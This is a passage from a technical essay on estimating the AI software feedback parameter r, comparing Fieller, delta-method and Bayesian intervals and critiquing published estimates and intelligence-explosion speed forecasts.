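Unlike the ratio, $D$ is unbiased and has a finite variance, however close input growth is to zero. For the running example:

| Case | $D$ | $s_D$ | 95% interval for $g_A - g_I$ | $p$-value for $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 0.36 | −0.76 to 0.66 | 0.89 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.58 | −1.19 to 1.09 | 0.93 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.76 | −1.54 to 1.44 | 0.95 |

The data provide almost no evidence about whether $r$ exceeds one, even in case A, where the ratio is well behaved. Perfect correlation between the two errors would reduce $s_D$ to 0.10 in case A and 0.20 in case B, but the difference would still be at most half a standard error from zero.

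With data this noisy, the test can reliably detect only values of $r$ far from 1. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With input growth of 1.15, the true $r$ would have to be 1.88 in case A and 2.42 in case B. Detecting an $r$ of 1.2 with the same probability would require a standard error of about 0.06 for each growth rate, a fifth of the current $s_A$.

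### Why equivalent tests can disagree

Dividing $D$ by $s_D$ gives Fieller's test statistic at $r = 1$, so the Fieller set contains 1 exactly when the difference test doesn't reject $r = 1$.

A delta-method interval can disagree with both. With uncorrelated errors, its test statistic for $r = 1$ is

$$\frac{\hat r - 1}{s_r} = \frac{\hat g_A - \hat g_I}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + \hat r^2 s_I^2}}$$

The delta-method test statistic has $D$ as its numerator, but its denominator contains $\hat r^2$ where $s_D^2$ has 1. The delta method therefore overstates the standard error when the estimate is above 1, which makes it harder to conclude that progress would accelerate, and understates it when the estimate is below 1, which makes it easier to conclude that progress would fade.

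If efficiency growth in case A were 2.00 instead of 1.10, the difference would be 0.85, or 2.4 standard errors. The Fieller interval for $r$ would be 1.10 to 2.83, while the delta-method interval would be 0.96 to 2.52, which includes 1. If efficiency growth in case B were 0.40, the delta-method interval would be −0.24 to 0.94, which appears to rule out acceleration. But the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors below zero, and the Fieller interval would extend to 2.73.

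As the intervals for $r$ and $1/r$ showed, the delta method can also disagree with itself. In the first example, with efficiency growth of 2.00, four versions of the same claim give these results:

| Hypothesis | Test statistic | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 1$ | 1.85 | 0.064 |
| $1/r = 1$ | −3.22 | 0.001 |
| $\ln r = 0$ | 2.41 | 0.016 |
| $g_A - g_I = 0$ | 2.36 | 0.018 |

Econometricians have long known about this problem. Gregory and Veall, in *Formulating wald tests of the restrictions implied by the rational expectations hypothesis*, found that small-sample results were extremely sensitive to the form of the restriction. Stata's manual page *Wald tests vary with nonlinear transforms* gives an example from a model of interest rates, in which testing $1/\beta = 1.5$ gives a $p$-value of 0.134 and testing the equivalent restriction $\beta = 2/3$ gives 0.052. For $r$, the difference is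 the version to trust, because only it is exactly normal when the growth-rate errors are normal.

### The probability that r exceeds one

A $p$-value isn't the probability that $r$ exceeds 1. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data. A flat prior treats all pairs of growth rates as equally plausible. After the data arrive, each true growth rate then has a normal distribution centred on its estimate, so

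$$P(g_A > g_I) = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{s_D}\right)$$

The probability that $g_A > g_I$ is 44.5% in case A, 46.6% in case B and 47.4% in case C. These figures include a small chance that input growth is negative, in which case $g_A > g_I$ does not imply $r > 1$. Requiring positive input growth leaves case A unchanged and lowers case B to 46.0% and case C to 44.6%.

Cases A and B have the same estimates, but the data in case B are worse, so its higher figure is not stronger evidence for acceleration. As the standard errors grow, the unrestricted probability approaches 50% whatever the estimates are, so a figure near 50% can result from either very imprecise estimates or precise estimates of an $r$ close to 1. The probability equals one minus the one-sided $p$-value for the hypothesis that $r$ is at most 1, so it adds no information to the test.

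A different prior can change the answer a great deal, especially when the data are imprecise. In many other fields of research, $r$ has been well below 1, so an analyst might start by expecting a difference of about −0.60, give or take 0.40, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.5 when input growth is 1.15. Combining this prior with the data lowers the probability to 13% in case A and 10% in case B.

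The choice of measure matters at least as much. Keeping the standard errors of case A and the flat prior, here is the probability for some of the alternative growth rates discussed earlier:

| Growth rates | $D$ | Probability that $r > 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input growth of 1.33 (physical compute instead of spending) | −0.23 | 26% |
| Running example | −0.05 | 44% |
| Input growth of 0.86 (staff at leading labs only) | 0.24 | 75% |
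| Efficiency growth of 1.77 (capability scale, within model families) | 0.62 | 96% |

A single probability therefore leaves out the most important uncertainty unless the analyst averages over these choices, which requires judging how plausible each one is.

### Net benefit in health economics

Health economists moved from ratios to differences for similar reasons. They used to summarise a new treatment by its cost-effectiveness ratio, $\Delta c/\Delta e$, where $\Delta c$ is the extra cost and $\Delta e$ the extra health. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, argued that confidence intervals for this ratio are inappropriate in many situations, and proposed a measure that doesn't divide by $\Delta e$. In its monetary form, the net benefit is

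$$b(k) = k\,\Delta e - \Delta c$$

where $k$ is the most that the buyer will pay for a unit of health. A positive net benefit means that the treatment is worth its price. For the feedback parameter, $\Delta c$ corresponds to efficiency growth, $\Delta e$ to input growth and $k$ to the threshold for $r$, so $g_A - k g_I$ is a net benefit with its sign reversed.

Heitjan (2000) showed in *Fieller's method and net health benefits* that the values of $k$ at which the net benefit isn't significantly different from zero are exactly the Fieller set for the ratio. Zethraeus and Löthgren (2000) reported the same equivalence. In *Statistical Methods for Cost-Effectiveness Research*, edited by Briggs (2003), Andrew Willan illustrates it with a prostate cancer trial. The treatment saved about $1,700 per patient and added about 13 quality-adjusted weeks of life, a ratio of −$134 per week. Willan plots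 the net benefit and its 95% limits against $k$ and reads the Fieller interval, −$1,764 to $378, from the points where the limits cross zero.

Willan also shows why a ratio can be a poor guide even without sampling error. A treatment that saves $2,000 and adds two years of life has the same ratio as one that saves $4,000 and adds four years, although the second is clearly better. This matters less for $r$, because input growth and efficiency growth are both positive at the leading labs, and ratios of positive quantities can be ranked meaningfully. For $r$, the problem arises only in simulated draws with negative input growth.

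Ben Van Hout, in the same volume, considers it premature to abandon ratios. The net benefit requires a value for $k$, and Dutch health policy had no consistent one. The Netherlands had accepted cervical cancer screening at about 7,000 per life year gained and lung transplants at about 80,000. A ratio lets readers apply their own limit. In another chapter, Daniel Heitjan addresses the problem by calculating the net benefit for a range of values of $k$. Plotting the probability that the net benefit is positive against $k$ gives an acceptability curve. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes this curve as the most widely used way to present this kind of uncertainty.

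### When the threshold isn't one

Van Hout's objection applies to $r$ as well, because the threshold is 1 only in the simplest model. An acceptability curve for $r$ shows the probability, under a flat prior, that $g_A$ exceeds $k g_I$:

| Threshold $k$ | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 44% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 6% |

The last row matters if research needs compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider research input of the form $I = K^w L^{1-w}$, known as a Cobb-Douglas function, where $K$ is compute, $L$ is labour and $w$ is about two thirds. If AI systems do all the labour on fixed hardware, $L$ grows in proportion to efficiency $A$ but $K$ stays constant, so research input grows only as $A^{1-w}$. Progress then accelerates if

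$$(1-w)\,r > 1$$

which means that $r$ must exceed 3.

Replacing the difference with $g_A - 3g_I$ tests whether $r$ is 3. This quantity is −2.35 in every case, and its standard error is $\sqrt{s_A^2 + 9s_I^2}$, or 0.67 in case A and 1.53 in case B. The test rejects an $r$ of 3 and every higher value in case A ($z = -3.50$), but it doesn't reject 3 in case B ($z = -1.54$, $p = 0.12$). The delta method would have rejected 3 in case B as well ($z = -4.16$), because it evaluates the standard error at an $r$ of 0.96 instead of 3.

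The compute weight $w$ had little effect on the estimate of $r$, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.75 raises the threshold from 2.4 to 4. The verdicts are the same across this range of thresholds because the upper Fieller limit is below the range in case A (1.74) and above it in case B (6.63). To reach a threshold of 3 with input growth of 1.15, efficiency would have to grow by 3.45 a year, or about 31-fold. The largest central estimate of efficiency growth compared earlier was 3.00.

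The Cobb-Douglas form is itself an assumption about how easily labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* derives the condition for other degrees of substitutability, measured by an elasticity $\sigma$:

- If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour can replace compute easily and the threshold is 1.
- If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas and the threshold is $1/(1-w)$.
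- If $\sigma$ is below 1, compute eventually limits research, and no value of $r$ is high enough as long as ideas get harder to find.

The paper estimates $\sigma$ in two ways from 27 annual observations of four labs. It gets 2.58 when it treats compute as the input to research, and −0.10 when it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, which means research needs more compute as models grow. A negative $\sigma$ is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies a threshold of 1 and the second implies that there is no threshold to cross, so better estimates of growth rates alone can't settle whether progress would accelerate.

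Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a threshold for current conditions, in which AI does only part of the research. They multiply $r$ by two elasticities, one for the effect of AI capability on research effort and one for the effect of software efficiency on capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. They put the first elasticity at about 0.09, from a rough calculation based on engineers' reported productivity gains, and the second at about 6.5. The threshold for $r$ is therefore 1/(0.09 × 6.5), or about 1.7.

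Cunningham and colleagues set both growth rates to $\ln 3$, which makes $r$ exactly 1, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough. In case A, the test of $r = 1.7$ gives a $p$-value of 0.06, so the data weakly support this conclusion but don't establish it. The threshold is also falling, because AI is becoming more useful for research. If the first elasticity reached 0.15, the threshold would fall back to about 1.

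### Whether two areas of software share the same r

Pooling growth rates across areas of software assumes that the areas share the same $r$. Fieller's method can't test this assumption because it needs a specific value $k$, such as 1 or 3, to turn a hypothesis about $r$ into one about $g_A - k g_I$. The hypothesis that two areas have the same $r$ doesn't specify that value.

Vogelsang avoids division in a different way. Using subscripts for the two areas, $g_{A1}/g_{I1} = g_{A2}/g_{I2}$ is equivalent to

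$$P = g_{I2}\,g_{A1} - g_{I1}\,g_{A2} = 0$$

With independent errors, the variance of the estimated $P$ is approximately

$$s_P^2 = g_{I2}^2 s_{A1}^2 + g_{I1}^2 s_{A2}^2 + g_{A2}^2 s_{I1}^2 + g_{A1}^2 s_{I2}^2$$

Suppose a second area has efficiency growth of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.25, and input growth of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10. Its $r$ is 2.25, compared with 0.96 in case A. The product $P$ is −0.60 with a standard error of 0.38, which gives a $p$-value of 0.11. Testing the difference between the two ratios with delta-method standard errors gives a $p$-value of 0.15. The two estimates are therefore compatible with a common $r$, even though they fall on opposite sides of one and the larger is more than twice the smaller.

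The product test isn't exact, because multiplying two estimates also multiplies their errors, and the variance formula ignores those terms. Vogelsang simulated its performance for trend slopes, with both true ratios equal to 1 and 10,000 repetitions per setting. With 50 observations, independent noise and a bandwidth chosen from the data, tests at the 5% level wrongly rejected equality this often:

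| Slope | Approximate z-score of each slope | Difference of ratios | Product test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.025 | 2.6 | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

As the trends weaken, both tests start to reject too rarely, the product test later than the difference of ratios. A rejection is therefore still credible when growth is poorly measured. Serial correlation is a bigger problem because it causes too many false rejections. When the noise persisted from one date to the next, the false rejection rate for steep trends rose to 12% for the difference of ratios and 16% for the product test. Widening the bandwidth to a quarter of the sample reduced both rates to about 9%, and to about 5% with 200 observations.

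The tests also differ in power, and which one is more powerful depends on the true ratios. With 100 observations, persistent noise, the wider bandwidth and denominator slopes of 0.05, the product test rejected the null hypothesis in 46% of samples when the true ratios were 1 and 3, compared with 10% for the difference of ratios. When the second ratio was 1/3 instead, the product test rejected in 20% of samples and the difference of ratios in 42%. Vogelsang recommends using both tests.

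For AI software, the evidence is too weak to say whether $r$ varies between areas. Erdil and colleagues report 90% ranges of 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning, 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming and 1.28 to 6.90 for SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles). Only the last range lies entirely above 1. But if the estimates are roughly log-normal with independent errors, even the two furthest apart, SAT solvers and linear programming, differ by only 1.3 standard errors. This doesn't show that they share an $r$, because a test this weak would miss a large difference.

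A significant difference also wouldn't necessarily mean that research works differently in the two areas. Vogelsang compared five temperature datasets for the same tropical atmosphere and found many significant differences between their trend ratios, which can only come from how the datasets were built. Two estimates of $r$ could likewise differ because one is based on published papers as the measure of research input and the other on staff and compute.

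## How the published ranges for r were produced

Some of the best-known published ranges for $r$ are Bayesian credible intervals, which contain a stated share of the posterior, the probability distribution that results from updating a prior with data. Another is a range that its creators chose by judgement. None of the best-known ranges is a delta-method, Fieller or bootstrap interval. Neither of the two kinds guarantees coverage in repeated samples, so its width can mean something quite different from the width of a Fieller interval.

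### One growth rate and four unknowns

Erdil and colleagues introduced the Bayesian approach for areas of software with too little data to fit the Jones law in the usual way. For each of four areas, they counted the researchers publishing over time but had only one average growth rate for efficiency. Their version of the law has four unknown parameters: $\lambda$, $\beta$, the scale constant $\theta$ and the size of random shocks. One growth rate can't determine all four parameters, so the analysis needs priors.

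For $\lambda$ and $\beta$ they used independent half-Cauchy distributions, which are the positive half of the Cauchy distribution. Each has a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.078 to 12.7. The prior for $r = \lambda/\beta$ then has density

$$p(r) = \frac{4}{\pi^2}\,\frac{\ln r}{r^2 - 1}$$

The prior on $r$ has a median of 1, because swapping $\lambda$ and $\beta$ turns $r$ into $1/r$, and its 90% range is 0.027 to 37.5. For large $x$, the prior probability that $r$ exceeds $x$ is about $(4/\pi^2)(1 + \ln x)/x$. This tail is heavier than the $1/x$ tail of a ratio of two normal estimates.

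Updating this prior on a single growth rate narrows it a great deal:

| Area | Efficiency gain over the period | Plain division | Posterior median | Middle 50% | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | about 10,000× | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.24 to 1.60 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| SAT solvers | about 1,400× | 4.17 | 3.54 | 2.64 to 4.23 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 21× | 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.10 to 2.01 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
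| Linear programming | 9× | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.68 to 1.51 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The percentiles also show how likely $r$ is to exceed 1, given the model and the prior. The probability is slightly above the prior's 50% for linear programming, a little over 75% for reinforcement learning, and over 95% for SAT solvers.

### Why one data point narrows the range so much

Much of the narrowing comes from the prior on $\theta$. Erdil and colleagues express efficiency's initial growth rate as a multiple $m$ of its long-run rate, $r g_I$, and give $m$ a half-Cauchy prior with a median of about 1. (A small adjustment keeps efficiency from going negative.) In the typical case under this prior, efficiency already grows at its long-run rate, so dividing its growth rate by $g_I$ gives the correct $r$.

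A simplified version shows what happens otherwise. Ignore the random shocks and suppose that input grows at a constant rate. Solving the Jones law over $T$ years gives

$$\left(\frac{A_T}{A_0}\right)^{\beta} = 1 + m\left(e^{\lambda g_I T} - 1\right)$$

If $m = 1$, this reduces to $r = g_A/g_I$ exactly. If not, write $G = \ln(A_T/A_0)$ for the total log gain in efficiency. Once $e^{\lambda g_I T}$ is large,

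$$r \approx \frac{g_A}{g_I}\left(1 - \frac{\ln m}{\beta G}\right)$$

The posterior is wide largely because $m$ and $\beta$ are unknown, and they matter less when the total efficiency gain is larger. The domains in the table with larger gains therefore have proportionally narrower 90% ranges. The upper end of the range is about 3 times the lower end for computer vision, which had the largest gain, 5 times for SAT solvers, 8 times for reinforcement learning, and 13 times for linear programming, which had the smallest.

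The formula also produces the heavy tails, because its correction term divides by $\beta$ and the half-Cauchy prior allows $\beta$ to be close to zero. On a log scale, the 90% ranges of these posteriors are between 3.2 and 4.3 times as wide as their middle 50%, compared with 2.4 times for a normal distribution. Converting the 90% range to a standard error as if the posterior were log-normal therefore overstates the spread near the centre and understates it in the far tails.

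All four posterior medians are lower than the estimates from plain division, by 1% for computer vision, 5% for reinforcement learning, 15% for SAT solvers and 29% for linear programming. A prior centred on 1 should lower estimates that start above 1, and lower them most where the data are weakest.

The choice of reference rate also affects the estimates. Erdil and colleagues warn that when efficiency has grown much more slowly than this rate, the update tends to attribute the slow growth to diminishing returns, which lowers $r$. If growth began at twice its long-run rate ($m = 2$) and $\beta$ stays at its posterior median, the simplified formula's estimate falls from 1.51 to 1.17 for linear programming and from 1.45 to 1.34 for computer vision. A single average growth rate can't show whether growth was slowing, so the data can't determine which starting rate is right.

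Erdil and colleagues still prefer the Bayesian estimate to plain division because both depend on the same model, but only the Bayesian one expresses some of the uncertainty. This is a fair reason to report a range, but a weaker reason to prefer the posterior median. The 29% reduction for linear programming reflects prior assumptions at least as much as evidence about linear programming.

### How a prior supplies an upper limit

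The running example shows what a prior can do when input growth is poorly measured. Give $r$ the prior density above, treat every positive value of input growth as equally plausible beforehand, and update on the two estimated growth rates. The resulting 95% credible intervals are:

| Case | Fieller set, positive values only | Credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43 to 1.74 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| B | 0.36 to 6.63 | 0.3 to 3.3 |
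| C | above 0.32 | 0.3 to 4.4 |

In case A the data are good enough that the prior makes little difference. In case C the data don't set an upper limit on $r$, so the limit of 4.4 comes from the prior. A prior uniform in $\ln r$ raises that limit to about 7 if it covers $r$ from 0.01 to 100, and lowers it to 2.9 if it covers $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6.

Using a prior in this way is fine if it describes what the analyst believes. Very large values of $r$ are implausible, and a Fieller set doesn't use that information. But these credible intervals are always bounded, so by the impossibility theorems they can't have 95% coverage for every possible rate of input growth. Anyone who publishes one should report how the upper limit changes under another reasonable prior.

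### The errors that never entered

The published Bayesian ranges leave out the standard errors of the two growth rates, which the calculation for the running example includes. Erdil and colleagues treat the efficiency gain and the researcher counts as exact, and the random shocks in their model represent real variation in progress rather than measurement error.

The SAT-solver range leaves out much of the uncertainty in its growth rate, which corresponds to a doubling every two years. Nobody measured that doubling time directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a paper's abstract, which concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. The model treats this rough inference as a precise observation, and the resulting range is the only one of the four that lies entirely above 1.

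The counts of researchers are also uncertain. They come from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and depend on which subject labels define an area. The computer vision count includes only researchers with papers labeled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Because each area has only one growth rate, we can't test whether another definition would fit better.

Epoch AI summarizes all four medians as above 1 but not significantly so. This doesn't match the published interval for SAT solvers, whose lower end is 1.28, but the caution is still sensible because the interval omits so much. Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish, where $r$ was slightly below 1. Stockfish has a long series of measurements, so its estimate depends far less on a prior.

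### The three ranges for AI

Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field, though Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of unique authors, the measure used in the 2024 study. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 and list three 90% credible intervals, but don't say which field each belongs to.

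One match is certain. Ho and Whitfill write that language models had the highest central estimate and an interval entirely above 1, and only 1.07 to 3.21 fits. The other two can be matched by the order in which they list the fields:

| Field | 90% interval, 2024 | 90% interval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
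| Language models | none | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The widths of the ranges support this matching, because in both years the upper limit is about 3 times the lower limit for computer vision and 7 or 8 times for reinforcement learning.

The language-model interval is the most relevant of the three and looks like the strongest evidence that $r$ exceeds 1, but that evidence is fragile, partly because it depends on the interval's confidence level. If the posterior is roughly log-normal, the 95% interval is 0.96 to 3.57, which includes 1.

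The second reason is that the interval again treats the growth rate of efficiency as exact. If that growth rate has the same relative error as in the running example (0.30/1.10, or 27%), and the error is independent of the other uncertainty, the 90% interval widens to about 0.91 to 3.8, because $r$ is roughly proportional to efficiency growth.

Third, the interval depends on the number of papers being a good measure of research input. Ho and Whitfill also estimated $r$ by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of OpenAI's research input, measured by spending and staff. This gave 0.96, which is outside their 90% interval for the same technology. Most of the difference probably comes from the input measures. If efficiency grew at 1.10 a year in both calculations, an $r$ near 1.9 implies that the number of papers grew at only about 0.6 a year, roughly half the rate of OpenAI's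 input.

Neither measure is clearly better. The measure based on papers about language processing omits work in other fields, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which Ho and Whitfill trace to computer vision. OpenAI's figures omit all academic research.

The spread in Tadepalli's simulated ratios comes from errors in the two growth rates rather than from priors on $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The central rates, 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, have a ratio of 1.07. This is below every central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. It is well inside the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but at the very bottom of the interval for language models.

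### From the exponents to a forecast of speed

Chan and colleagues also use the 2025 estimates to forecast that progress would speed up tenfold within about 17 months. The forecast uses the exponents $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, each an average of the central estimates for the three fields. How quickly progress accelerates in the forecast depends on the difference between these exponents.

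The difference is much less certain than the ratio. In the 2024 results for computer vision, the 90% range is 0.22 to 4.05 for $\beta$ and 0.29 to 6.02 for $\lambda$. Each upper limit is about 20 times the lower one, compared with 3 times for $r$. When one exponent is high the other tends to be high too, so the errors largely cancel in the ratio. They don't cancel in the difference, which can be written as

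$$\lambda - \beta = \beta\,(r - 1)$$

For a given $r$ above 1, the strength of the acceleration is proportional to $\beta$. If the first doubling takes $T_1$, the time until progress is ten times as fast is approximately

$$\frac{0.9\,T_1}{1 - 2^{-\beta(r-1)}}$$

Keeping $r$ at 1.40/1.01, or 1.39, and $T_1$ at 4.5 months gives very different forecasts for different values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Source of the value | Time to a tenfold speed-up |
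|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | lower end of the range for computer vision | nearly 6 years |
| 0.48 | Stockfish | nearly 3 years |
| 1.01 | average used in the forecast | 17 months |
| 4.05 | upper end of the range for computer vision | 6 months |

The average of 1.01 is also almost the same as the prior median of 1, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. When both series grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of the exponents, so the prior largely determines their size. Erdil and colleagues chose the half-Cauchy distribution because it is vague, not because they had evidence that $\beta$ is near 1. Much of the 17-month figure therefore comes from the choice of prior.

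Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are too limited to estimate the exponents well. They also consider estimates of $\lambda$ above 1 unrealistic, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace of progress. Capping $\lambda$ at 1 while keeping $r$ at 1.39 lowers $\beta$ to 0.72 and lengthens the forecast from 17 to about 23 months.

Dividing the median of $\lambda$ by the median of $\beta$ doesn't generally give the median of $r$. For linear programming, the posterior medians of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 1.26 and 1.29, whose ratio is 0.98, but the posterior median of $r$ is 1.08. These two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold $r = 1$, although they come from the same posterior.

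A better forecast would draw $\lambda$ and $\beta$ together from the posterior, calculate the time to a tenfold speed-up for each pair, and report the percentiles. For pairs with $r$ below 1, the speed-up would never reach tenfold. The 17-month figure is best read as an example of what happens if $r$ is about 1.4 and $\beta$ about 1. Chan and colleagues make it conditional on $r$ staying at these levels and no other bottleneck appearing, but they give no range for the time.

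### Forethought's range

Davidson and Houlden (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They wanted to estimate $r$ at the moment when AI systems take over all AI research. Historical data can't provide that value directly, so they started from an empirical ratio and adjusted it by judgement.

Better software makes automated researchers more capable as well as more numerous, but the ratio counts only their number. Davidson and Houlden therefore converted gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers, which raises $r$. Another adjustment lowers $r$, because partly automated research will already have found some of the easiest improvements before research is fully automated. The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish as more researchers work in parallel on a fixed supply of computing power.

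Estimates of these conversions can differ widely. Davidson's median values implied that a tenfold increase in effective training compute would make a fixed number of AI researchers about 4 times as productive. A later calculation, based partly on a survey of researchers at AI labs, gave 2.2 times. Davidson took this as a sign that the original estimate may have given ability too much weight, but also doubted the lower figure because it would make better models less valuable than running more copies.

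The simulation draws $r$ from a log-uniform distribution, which makes every equal percentage change within the range equally likely. The median is then the geometric mean of the limits, $\sqrt{0.4 \times 3.6} = 1.2$. With limits $L$ and $U$ on either side of 1, the probability that $r$ exceeds 1 is

$$\frac{\ln U}{\ln U - \ln L}$$

With limits of 0.4 and 3.6, the probability is 58%, which matches Forethought's statement that progress would probably (about 60%) accelerate at first. The probability depends only on the two limits. Halving the lower limit to 0.2 would reduce it to 44%, and doubling the upper limit to 7.2 instead would raise it to 68%.

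A log-uniform distribution also gives no probability to values outside its bounds, so the simulation never draws an $r$ above 3.6. This excludes nearly half of the posterior for SAT solvers, which has a median of 3.54. SAT solvers may be a poor guide to AI research, but excluding values above 3.6 is a judgement.

Critics argued that the forecast looked more precise than the evidence justified. They worried that simulations and formal growth models would lead casual readers to overestimate how much the data constrain the answer. Their strongest example was the assumed limit on how far software can improve, because they could find no argument ruling out much larger values.

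Davidson replied that the model takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. In Davidson's view, the simulation shows what the assumptions imply and lets readers substitute their own. The forecast rounds its results to one significant figure and repeatedly calls its inputs guesswork. Davidson agreed that it was misleading to call the forecast an estimate of "exactly" how big the explosion would be, and removed the word.

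For $r$, the reply is mostly convincing. A range whose upper end is nine times its lower end hardly implies precision, and stating the distribution lets readers check how the 58% arises. But the critics are right about how readers should use that number. It summarises two researchers' judgement about the limits of $r$, and it would be a mistake to count it as evidence separate from the historical estimates they started from.
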